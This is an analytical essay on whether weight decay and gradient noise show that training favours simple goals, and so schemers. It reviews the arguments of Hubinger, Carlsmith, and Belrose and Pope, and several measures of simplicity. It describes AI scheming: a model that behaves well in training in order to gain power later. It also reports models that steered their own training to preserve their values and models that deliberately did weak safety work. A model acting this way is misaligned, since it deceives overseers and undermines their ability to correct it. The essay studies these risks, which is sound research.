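# Does compression by weight decay and gradient noise show that training favours simple goals?

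## Training, parameter symmetry and the question of goals

An AI system is scheming if it behaves well during training because good behaviour will help it gain power later. Researchers have not yet observed enough to know how likely scheming is, so much of the debate rests on theoretical arguments about the kinds of system that training tends to produce. One argument is that training favours simple solutions, and that a schemer's goals can be simpler than the goals its developers want. Deep learning theorists have found that two ordinary features of training, weight decay and gradient noise, compress neural networks by making neurons vanish or become copies of one another. Whether this compression supports the argument about goals depends on what "simple" means in each case.

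### How a network learns

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Two common activation functions are tanh, which is S-shaped and symmetric about zero, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training changes only the weights.

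The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Using all the data at every step would be slow, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, write the update as

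$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \frac{\eta}{\beta}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}^{(t)}} \nabla \ell(\theta^{(t)}; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ is the full set of weights, η is the learning rate (the step size), β is the number of examples in the batch, and ℓ is the loss on one example.

Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on the full data set. Suppose four training examples give slopes of −1, 1, 3 and 5 for some weight. The full gradient is 2, but a batch of two examples can give anything from 0 to 4. The noise averages to zero over all possible batches, but its size varies with the current weights, and it disappears in any direction in which all the examples give the same slope. The noise has a larger effect on training when the learning rate is higher or the batch is smaller.

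### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take the rule from a 1988 paper by Hanson and Pratt:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha \nabla f_t(\theta_t)$$

where λ is the fraction, α the learning rate and f the loss on the batch. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero and it decays exponentially. A weight that helps to lower the loss settles roughly where the shrinking and the gradient balance.

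Engineers can get the same effect by adding the penalty (λ′/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where the weight norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of the penalty is λ′θ, so each step of SGD subtracts an extra αλ′θ. When λ′ = λ/α, this is the same as the shrinking step above.

The equivalence fails for Adam, a popular alternative to SGD that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the shrinking too, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore made the shrinking a separate step, outside the gradient calculation. The resulting method, AdamW, achieved a 15% relative reduction in test error on image benchmarks, and according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) it is now the default in many software frameworks.

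In the widely used PyTorch implementation, which *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) follows, AdamW multiplies every weight at each step by one minus the product of the learning rate and a decay coefficient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 0.1 as the typical coefficient for large language models. With a learning rate of 0.001, the factor would be 0.9999, and a weight with no gradient would lose half its size in about 6,900 steps.

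Later claims about small weights depend on whether weight decay is a penalty or a separate step. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no penalty of the simple form above reproduces separate weight decay in an optimiser that scales gradients differently for different weights. In the idealised case where the scaling factors never change, the separate step acts like a penalty that multiplies each squared weight by its scaling factor, so it penalises weights with large past gradients more heavily. Weight decay therefore trades the loss against the plain weight norm exactly under SGD, but only loosely under AdamW.

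### Three symmetries and their symmetric states

Many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey a long list of them, but a very small network is enough to show the main ones. Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, whose output is

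$$u_1\,\sigma(w_1 x) + u_2\,\sigma(w_2 x)$$

where σ is the activation function, w₁ and w₂ are the incoming weights and u₁ and u₂ the outgoing ones.

Swapping the two neurons, each with its incoming and outgoing weight, only changes the order of a sum. The output stays the same.

If σ is tanh, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the two minus signs cancel.

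If σ is ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weight w by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight u by the same number leaves its output unchanged. For example, a neuron with w = 2 and u = 3 contributes 6x for positive x, and so does one with w = 6 and u = 1. Both give the same loss on the data, but weight decay favours the first because its squared weights add up to 13 rather than 37.

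Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have further symmetries. Their attention layers use the query and key matrices only through their product, so any invertible change to one can be cancelled by a matching change to the other, leaving the output the same.

A symmetric state is a setting of the weights that the symmetry leaves unchanged. Swapping two neurons leaves the weights unchanged only if the neurons are identical. The output is then 2uσ(wx), which a network with one hidden neuron and twice the outgoing weight could also compute. A sign flip or a rescaling leaves a neuron's weights unchanged only if both are zero, in which case the neuron contributes nothing and can be deleted. In each case, a smaller network could compute the same function. Symmetries between pairs of matrices, such as those in attention, can instead lead to low rank, meaning that the matrices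 act along fewer independent directions than their size allows.

SGD on its own cannot leave these states. Two identical neurons receive identical gradients from every batch, so they stay identical. A neuron at zero stays there because the gradient on its incoming weight is proportional to its outgoing weight, which is zero, and the gradient on its outgoing weight is proportional to σ(0), which is also zero for tanh, ReLU and most modern activation functions. Chen and colleagues count 1,000 states with a neuron at zero and 499,500 with a pair of identical neurons in a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons.

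*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) addresses why training would enter a symmetric state. It treats the symmetry as a mirror. Two mirrored settings of the weights have equal loss, and the point halfway between them lies on the mirror and has a smaller norm. For example, if the incoming weights are 3 and 1 and the outgoing weights are equal, the swap gives 1 and 3, and the halfway point is 2 and 2. The squares of the incoming weights add up to 8 at the halfway point, compared with 10 on either side.

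However, the halfway point may compute a different function. If the task needs two neurons that do different jobs, making them identical raises the loss, which counteracts weight decay. Collapse here means movement into a symmetric state, and the theorems of Ziyin and of Chen and colleagues give conditions under which weight decay or gradient noise causes it.

### What it means for a model to have a goal

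A goal isn't written down anywhere in this machinery. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes behavioural and mechanistic accounts of what people may mean when they attribute a goal to a trained network. On a behavioural account, a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese if assuming that goal predicts its movements well. On a mechanistic account, researchers look for the goal in the system's internal states.

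Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goals behaviourally. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view it as performing that task well there, even if the model doesn't represent the goal internally or desire it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses a stricter definition, in which a system is goal-directed if it is well understood as using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either approach yields an objective measure. For example, a mouse's path through one maze may be consistent with wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

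The choice of account matters for arguments about simplicity. If a goal is only a good description of behaviour, its simplicity is a property of the description, and it is unclear why training should respond to it. Training can favour a simple goal only if the goal affects the weights, for instance by needing fewer of them to represent it.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Several goals can lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used rewards to train agents in the video game CoinRun. The agent started on the left of each level and received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the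 level. Throughout training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In a second experiment, the same team trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, even though the reward had not favoured colour over shape.

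Sometimes an agent learns the wrong goal even though its training data contain the information needed to distinguish that goal from the right one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available as protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although only apples had earned it a reward. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not make this mistake.

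Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of best policies under all the conditions that occur in training. In one of their examples, a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say, and these differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that does well under the training conditions, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, provided the two goals diverge enough there.

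This result shows what is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods tend to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, a tendency called inductive bias. According to Shah and colleagues, the solution that emerges depends on this bias and on chance, such as the random starting weights. The preference for yellow over diagonal is a narrow example of inductive bias, and a general preference for simple solutions would be a much broader one.

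### Schemers

The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal, but it had no plan to deceive anyone. Here, a schemer is a model that does plan to deceive, performing well in training in order to gain power later for goals its developers did not intend. Many writers call such a model deceptively aligned. According to Carlsmith, a schemer must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about consequences beyond the period over which training shapes its behaviour, and expect good performance now to bring power later, to itself or to other AI systems.

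Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a robot example borrowed from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues. Developers train the robot to go to location A, but it wants to reach location B as often as possible over the long run. If it heads for B during training, the training process will change its goal. So it goes to A until training is over, and then goes to B. An honest robot that wanted to reach A, or one that wanted only the reward, would have behaved the same way during training.

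When Carlsmith wrote in 2023, no one had found a schemer that arose naturally. More recent models have come closer. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, a November 2026 forum post by N8 Programs, cites attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to preserve its values by steering its training, and deliberately weak work on safety research by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The post calls these "sparks of scheming", elements of the behaviour without the coherence or malice of full scheming.

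The robot's case also shows why simplicity enters the debate. The robot would still go to A in training if any number of other destinations replaced B. If many goals would lead a model to equally good performance, and if training favours the simplest solution, the simplest of those goals may well belong to a schemer. This argument assumes that training favours simplicity in a sense that applies to goals. Researchers have observed that weight decay and gradient noise can merge neurons, remove them or lower the rank of weight matrices, and the question is whether these effects amount to simplicity in that sense.

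## Writing out the argument and what it needs from training

According to the simplicity argument, training favours simple solutions, and schemers can have simpler goals than other models. According to the counting argument, far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to perform well for some other reason. Both arguments rely on the fact that good performance does not determine a model's goal. Evidence that training compresses networks might support the simplicity argument, but some versions of the counting argument do not depend on it.

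### Hubinger's argument from inductive bias

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for expecting schemers in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A schemer and a model that shares its developers' aims can behave identically in training, though *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out that the outcomes in deployment may be radically different. Which of the two training produces must therefore depend on inductive bias, not performance.

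Hubinger illustrates this with an image classifier trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape fit the training data equally well, but when researchers swap the colours, they always find that the classifier has learned colour.

He then assumes that the training tasks are so hard and so varied that a model must fully understand what its developers want to do well. That excludes cases like the CoinRun agent, which ran to the right instead of seeking the coin, because varied training would expose the mistake. Three types of model remain. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective built into it as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has a different long-term goal and performs well so that training will not remove that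 goal.

Hubinger considers high and low path dependence separately. If path dependence is high, runs of the same training process can produce very different models, depending on what each model learned first. For example, researchers who fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on the same data got models that sometimes generalised in completely different ways. In the high case, he argues that a model will probably understand its training process before its own rough goals match the developers' objective. Making those rough goals long-term is then a small change that immediately improves performance, because it gives the model a reason to do whatever training rewards. This argument relies on the path that training takes and does not appeal to simplicity.

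If path dependence is low, similar training runs all converge on the simplest solution that fits, whatever happened early on. Hubinger's example is a network that spends a long time on an arithmetic task without finding the rule and then settles on the exact algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence in 2022, and it is here that he needs simplicity. He splits a model into three parts and adds up their complexity:

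$$C(\text{model}) = C(\text{world model}) + C(\text{optimisation procedure}) + C(\text{goal})$$

C is roughly the length of the code needed to write each part down. The world model is the model's information about its surroundings, and the optimisation procedure is the part that works out how to reach a goal. Every type of model that performs well needs a good world model and a good optimisation procedure, so Hubinger takes those two terms to be the same for all of them and only the goal term to differ.

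An internally aligned model's goal has to include the developers' whole objective. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a way of identifying what the developers want, but that can be complicated too. Hubinger compares this model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. The duckling's rule is short and usually picks out its mother, but it fails if a human raises the duckling, and a rule that works in every case is longer. A schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available, such as one about gold coins, paperclips or stamps. As the developers' objective becomes more complicated, the aligned models' goals have to get longer while the schemer's stays the same length, so past some point the schemer has the shortest total description.

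How much this matters depends on how steeply training favours a lower total. Suppose that each extra bit of complexity halves the probability that training produces a model. The odds of getting a schemer over an aligned model would then be

$$2^{\,C(\text{aligned goal}) - C(\text{schemer's goal})}$$

A gap of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. Hubinger thinks developers might overcome such a gap with fairly modest changes to training, but a gap of 10,000 bits might require them to redesign it completely. He does not know how large the gap is.

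Schemers have one disadvantage in his analysis, which is that they need extra computation to reason from their long-term goal to the conclusion that they should perform well now. A training process that favoured fast algorithms would penalise this. Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on such a penalty, because he thinks that networks generalise well by being simple, not fast. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models able to fit the training data did worst on new data. He concludes that training will produce schemers by default under either kind of path dependence, though he presents the three-part sum as a simplified picture, not as a prediction of what real models will look like inside.

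### Carlsmith's counting and simplicity arguments

Carlsmith separates the counting argument from any claim about simplicity. Suppose that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within each episode, the period over which training shapes its behaviour. A non-schemer that scores well must want those coins, the reward itself, or something that almost always comes with them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, as long as scheming is a good way to get them. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible high-scoring models, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. He calls the direct step from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" the strict counting argument.

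Carlsmith does not rely on that step. It would be sound if training were equally likely to produce each model that scores well, but training may favour one class of models over another. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is weak evidence about where Bob ate, since he may prefer Mexican food. Counting arguments also tend to leave out how much selection is going on. For example, people build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts works.

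He illustrates this with an invented case of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio. A very large training run may involve more than a million steps. The example shows only that an enormous ratio of goals need not be hard to overcome, not that training would use those steps to avoid schemers.

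The hazy counting argument is the version that persuades Carlsmith. There seem to be many ways in which a model could become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them. The number of goals still matters, though less directly. For example, Carlsmith would give little weight to the idea that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get a pay rise, since only one narrow goal would give a model that reason. He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled, but some argument of this kind accounts for a good part of his 2023 estimate that ordinary training methods had a roughly 25% chance of turning an advanced, goal-directed model that understands its own situation into a schemer.

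His simplicity argument uses the number of goals differently. Many goals would motivate scheming, and the simplest goal in a large collection is likely to be simpler than the simplest in a small one, so training that selects for simple goals may favour schemers. This matters only if training does favour simplicity. The most convincing reason Carlsmith finds is that an algorithm which uses fewer of the network's parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which should improve performance. His measure is parameter simplicity, whereas Hubinger mostly has description length in mind.

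Carlsmith warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. Suppose one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer. "The murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", so some people would call it the simpler hypothesis. In that sense, simple hypotheses are likely by definition. Occam's razor, the claim that simpler things are more likely, is informative only because it uses an idea of simplicity that is independent of probability. Likewise, someone who already assumes that most high-scoring models are schemers can call "training produces a schemer" a simple hypothesis, but the simplicity argument is about the schemer's algorithm, and this assumption gives no reason to think that algorithm is simple.

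He also doubts that the planning part of Hubinger's sum is the same for every model. A schemer has to work out why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, and that reasoning may take up parameters of its own. If so, these extra parameters offset some of those the schemer saves on its goal.

Very strong selection for simplicity creates a further difficulty. Suppose "as much hydrogen as possible" is the simplest long-term goal a model could have. Training that strongly favours simple goals, whatever path it takes, should then produce a schemer whose goal is hydrogen, even if every task was about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. Strong selection would also undermine the usual motive for scheming, which is to protect one's goal from training. A model can't protect its goal by performing well if training keeps simplifying that goal regardless of performance.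 Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but he thinks the advantage may be very small.

### Belrose and Pope's objections

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both the strict and the hazy counting arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that both depend on the principle of indifference, under which every outcome gets the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. But the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For a die, treating the six faces as equally likely gives each a probability of one in six, while treating every angle at which the die could come to rest as equally likely implies that it should often end up balanced on a corner.

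Their main evidence is a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network overfits when it does well on its training data but badly on new data. To generalise, a network has to compute one of a fairly narrow set of functions, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. There are many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this argument training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

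Belrose and Pope count the possible functions in an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which a network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. With 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, there are about 10^430,100,828 functions that assign a sum to each pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions get all 992 training problems right, and the share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. In practice, networks trained on this task do generalise.

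Networks can overfit, so the failure must have another explanation. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whom Belrose and Pope cite, deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. They found solutions with nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these solutions lay close to the path of ordinary SGD, which still reached a solution with 98.5% accuracy.

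This is strong evidence against treating training as a uniform draw from all the functions that fit the data, but weaker evidence about schemers. An overfitting network fails on new examples of the task it learned, whereas a schemer would do well on them and misbehave only when it saw a real chance of gaining power. A bias towards networks that generalise therefore doesn't by itself favour honest models over schemers.

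Belrose and Pope anticipate the reply that goals differ from functions. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to fundamental variables, the ones that explain the others. If a model had a separate "goal slot" and everything it did followed from what the slot contained, counting goals might be legitimate even though counting behaviours is not. Belrose and Pope call this picture goal realism and reject it. On their view, a trained network has learned a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and people describe some of the resulting behaviour as pursuit of a goal. They add that separating a goal from the machinery that pursues it is inefficient, because a general-purpose planner has to keep information that is useless for the task.

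Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit objective inside a system need not be the system's goal in any useful sense. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through enough plans, it would probably find odd ones that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. But they don't expect it to start plotting against lawyers. The example shows that an internal score and an overall aim can differ, though it is less informative about a system whose planning covers its own training and deployment, which is the kind Carlsmith has in mind.

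They object separately to the simplicity argument. "Simple" can mean several things, and if it means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then it just means "likely". Carlsmith gives a similar warning himself. They also offer a second parallel, in which an overfitting network could compute something as simple as a constant on all new data, so a preference for simplicity should produce overfitting. This parallel is weaker than the one about counting, because the network would need one rule for the training examples, another for everything else and a way to tell them apart, which is not obviously simpler than one rule for both.

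Finally, Belrose and Pope argue that what researchers know about inductive bias counts against schemers. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% is far higher, though it applies only to models that already have goals and understand their situation.

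### Counting programs and weight settings

Defenders of the counting argument replied that Belrose and Pope were wrong to count functions. A function is only a table of inputs and outputs, while training produces particular weights that carry out a particular algorithm. Some functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than others.

The network with two tanh neurons from the previous section shows why. A function that needs two different neurons can be computed by exactly eight settings of the weights, because the neurons can come in either order and each can have either sign. A function that needs only one neuron can be computed by infinitely many, because the two neurons can have the same incoming weight and divide the outgoing weight between them in any proportion, or one neuron can have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weight. Other things being equal, randomly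 chosen weights are more likely to compute something close to the one-neuron function. A count of weight settings can therefore favour simple functions and need not predict overfitting.

Some evidence suggests that this is the relevant count. Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how likely SGD is to find a given function with how likely that function is to result from drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the data. The two probabilities were fairly similar. If this holds for large models, the question is what share of the well-performing weight settings produce schemers. Answering it would require counting the ways a network can implement each kind of model, including symmetries, and researchers do not understand the weights of large networks well enough to do that.

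In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger defended counting programs instead. The argument uses a simple computer that reads its program from a tape, where each new bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The tape begins with a given program of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so a program that is 10 bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely. Equal odds for each bit therefore strongly favour short programs. Belrose answered that she saw no reason to expect reasoning about such machines to carry over to neural networks. The derivation is correct for the machine, but SGD does not read programs from a random tape, and we would need separate evidence that it behaves as if it did.

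When programs are weighted this way, the probability of getting a schemer depends on both the number of goals of each kind and their lengths. Suppose there are 1,000 schemer-like goals of 30 bits each and one honest goal of 20 bits. Each schemer-like goal is 1,024 times less likely than the honest one, so all 1,000 together are slightly less likely than the honest goal. If the honest goal took 25 bits, the schemer-like goals together would be about 31 times as likely as the honest one. Nobody has measured the number of such goals or their lengths in real models.

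Readers debated this in later reviews under Belrose and Pope's essay. One reader described counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same thing, because a short specification leaves the remaining bits free, so many complete programs match it. Another, more sceptical, asked what the counting adds once simplicity has set the weights. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but anyone can be confident that the bias is close to 60%. A defender replied that every such argument needs some way of weighting the possibilities, and that under all the reasonable ones he could think of, most of the weight falls on goals other than those the developers want. The sceptic answered that the same reasoning seems to rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants, which work because networks so often generalise as people hope.

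*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) traces the difficulty to Bertrand's paradox. In this old puzzle, one has to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is one in three. It is one in two if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and one in four if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. The answers differ because each method treats different things as equally likely, and "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which things those are.

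A commenter there objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space, such as the set of all possible weights for an enormous language model. The post's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train models. That seems fair. A count of goals can show that scheming is worth considering, but getting a probability from it also requires a stated prior, meaning a distribution over the kinds of model that training could produce.

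### Four requirements for the simplicity argument

The simplicity argument provides such a prior, in which simpler models are more likely. It gives a reason to expect schemers only if four things are true.

1. Training selects on a measure of simplicity that someone has named, such as description length or the number of parameters in use, and that does not simply mean "likely".
2. The selection is strong enough to decide between models that perform equally well, whatever the order in which they learned things and whatever other biases training has.
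3. The measure applies to goals, so that a network with a simpler goal scores better on it than an otherwise similar network with a more complicated one.
4. Schemers score better on it than the alternatives do, after adding the cost of any extra reasoning that scheming requires.

Collapse is most relevant to the requirement of a named measure. Theorists can prove and experimenters can check that weight decay and gradient noise reduce the number of distinct working neurons or the effective rank of a weight matrix. Both quantities are well defined, and measuring them requires no assumptions about schemers. Experiments can also show how strong the selection is by recording how much collapse happens at realistic settings and whether it changes which of two equally good solutions a network learns.

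The same evidence could bear on whether the measure applies to goals, but only if researchers also showed that a model's goal takes up neurons or rank that training could save by giving it a different goal. Carlsmith cautions that training's bias towards simple functions may not extend to goals. One explanation of the bias is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, so simple functions predict them better, but those patterns don't determine what a model should want.

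The argument requires that schemers score better, and collapse gives almost no evidence about whether they do. A network could lose half its neurons whether its goal was to make paperclips or to help its users. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how much capacity different goals take up in networks with the same knowledge of the world.

The strict version of the counting argument treats every well-performing model as equally likely. A strong preference for simple models would therefore contradict it, unless its defenders weight the count by simplicity, in which case their argument must also meet the four requirements. Carlsmith's hazy version does not use the simplicity premise, so it would still stand if compression turned out to have no effect on goals. Evidence that training favours models that do not scheme would weaken it.

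## Choosing a measure of simplicity

The simplicity argument requires a measure of simplicity that training selects on and that also favours schemers' goals. Writers use at least five measures: the number of parameters in use, description length, circuit size, weight norm and the local learning coefficient. These can rank the same networks differently, so evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about another.

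### Parameters in use

Parameter simplicity is how few parameters a network uses to carry out an algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers this measure because it refers to a resource that training has to work with and doesn't require translating the network into another language first. He leaves open exactly how to count the parameters.

The total number of weights in a network is a poor measure of simplicity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network can reach a given loss by memorising its training data, which uses a large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses few. Pruning is one way to estimate how many weights are in use. Researchers set weights to zero, often starting with the smallest, until the loss has risen by a preset amount, and then count the weights that remain. The count depends on that amount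 and on the order of removal.

A parameter count also leaves out how precisely each parameter has to be set. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), whose only parameter is α. With enough digits in α, such a curve can match any pattern of positive and negative values at a suitably chosen set of points, however many there are. The count also omits running time, since a network that applies the same weights repeatedly has no more of them than one that applies them once.

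### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to write an algorithm down in a chosen language. Hubinger mostly has this measure in mind. Carlsmith calls it "re-writing simplicity" and imagines working out what a messy network does, then rewriting it in a language such as Python.

The ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen general-purpose computer. No algorithm can calculate it in every case, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually stop with the right output, and no general method can tell whether it will.

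In practice, researchers use approximations, such as running a standard compression method on a list of a function's outputs or compressing the network itself. Urdshals and colleagues round each weight to one of a limited number of values, and look for the smallest number of values that keeps the rise in loss below a threshold, 0.5 in their main experiments. This shows how many bits the weights need given the network's architecture, but a well-written Python program that computes the same function might be far shorter.

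Description length ignores running time, which affects the case for expecting schemers. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a member of Hubinger's audience suggested that a schemer must be more complex than other models because it has to represent both its own goal and the training process. Hubinger replied that a schemer needs more computation but not more code. Its weights do not have to store what its developers want, because it works this out while running, using a world model that any capable network has.

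Hubinger also describes simplicity as the number of bits needed to pick out a model from the space of all models, and makes a first estimate by counting the models of each type. That count is a different quantity from the length of any one model's description.

### Circuit size

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) defines circuit size as the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit that computes a function. Such a circuit has no loops, so a step that a program repeats a million times needs a million copies of its gates.

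A neural network outputs real numbers, which a circuit can only approximate. Jacot therefore asks how quickly the smallest circuit that stays within a permitted error ε grows as ε shrinks. If its size grows as ε to the power −γ, a smaller γ means a simpler function. With γ = 2, halving the error takes four times as many gates. Jacot infers a γ of about 18 from published error rates of language models, so halving their error would take about 260,000 times as many gates.

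For Jacot, finding the smallest circuit is a weaker and more attainable version of finding the shortest program. The two differ most when the running time is much longer than the program. Even the weaker problem is hard, and Jacot cites the view that no known method does much better than trying every circuit. A practical substitute is to ask how many connections one could remove from a network without changing its outputs much. In its simplest form, Jacot's measure of this is

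$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \left\| \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i} \right\|$$

where f is the function the network computes. Each weight θᵢ counts in proportion to its size and to how strongly it affects the output. Jacot's theorems use a more complicated version.

### Weight norm

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is the easiest of the five to calculate. It is also the one weight decay acts on most directly. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) uses it as a stand-in for description length in a theorem about networks that run in a loop and store each weight to a fixed precision.

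Networks that compute the same function can have different norms, as with the rescaled ReLU neurons in the first section. Spreading a computation over more weights also lowers the norm. If a neuron receives 100 copies of the same input, 100 weights of 0.01 produce the same output as a single weight of 1, but their norm is 0.1 instead of 1.

In real networks, the norm can differ greatly from other measures of simplicity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, trained an image classifier with 27 combinations of training settings and compared each network's norm with the gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data. Networks with larger norms tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what we would expect if a small norm marked the kind of simplicity that helps networks generalise. The settings differed in many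 ways at once, so this doesn't show that reducing the norm is useless.

In another of their experiments, a network learning modular division first memorised its examples and only much later found a rule that worked on new ones. Its norm rose throughout. Their own measure, which is how far the network's outputs depart from a straight line as the input moves from one example to another, peaked around the time the network found the rule and then fell. The general rule was therefore simpler than the memorised answers by their measure, but more complex by the norm.

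### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure how exactly the weights around a solution have to be set. Take a point where the loss is at a local minimum, and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is higher by less than a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region typically follows the law

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

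where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2 to the power λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a point inside the region. A low coefficient means that the weights have a lot of freedom, which counts as simple.

For a network with two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, and λ is 1. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. With the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the region has long arms in which one weight can move freely while the other stays near zero, and λ is only 1/4. Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables. Rescaling a ReLU neuron therefore changes the norm of the weights but not λ.

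To estimate λ, researchers let the weights wander at random around the trained solution, with a pull that keeps them close to it, and record how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\text{average loss while wandering} - \text{loss at the solution}\right)$$

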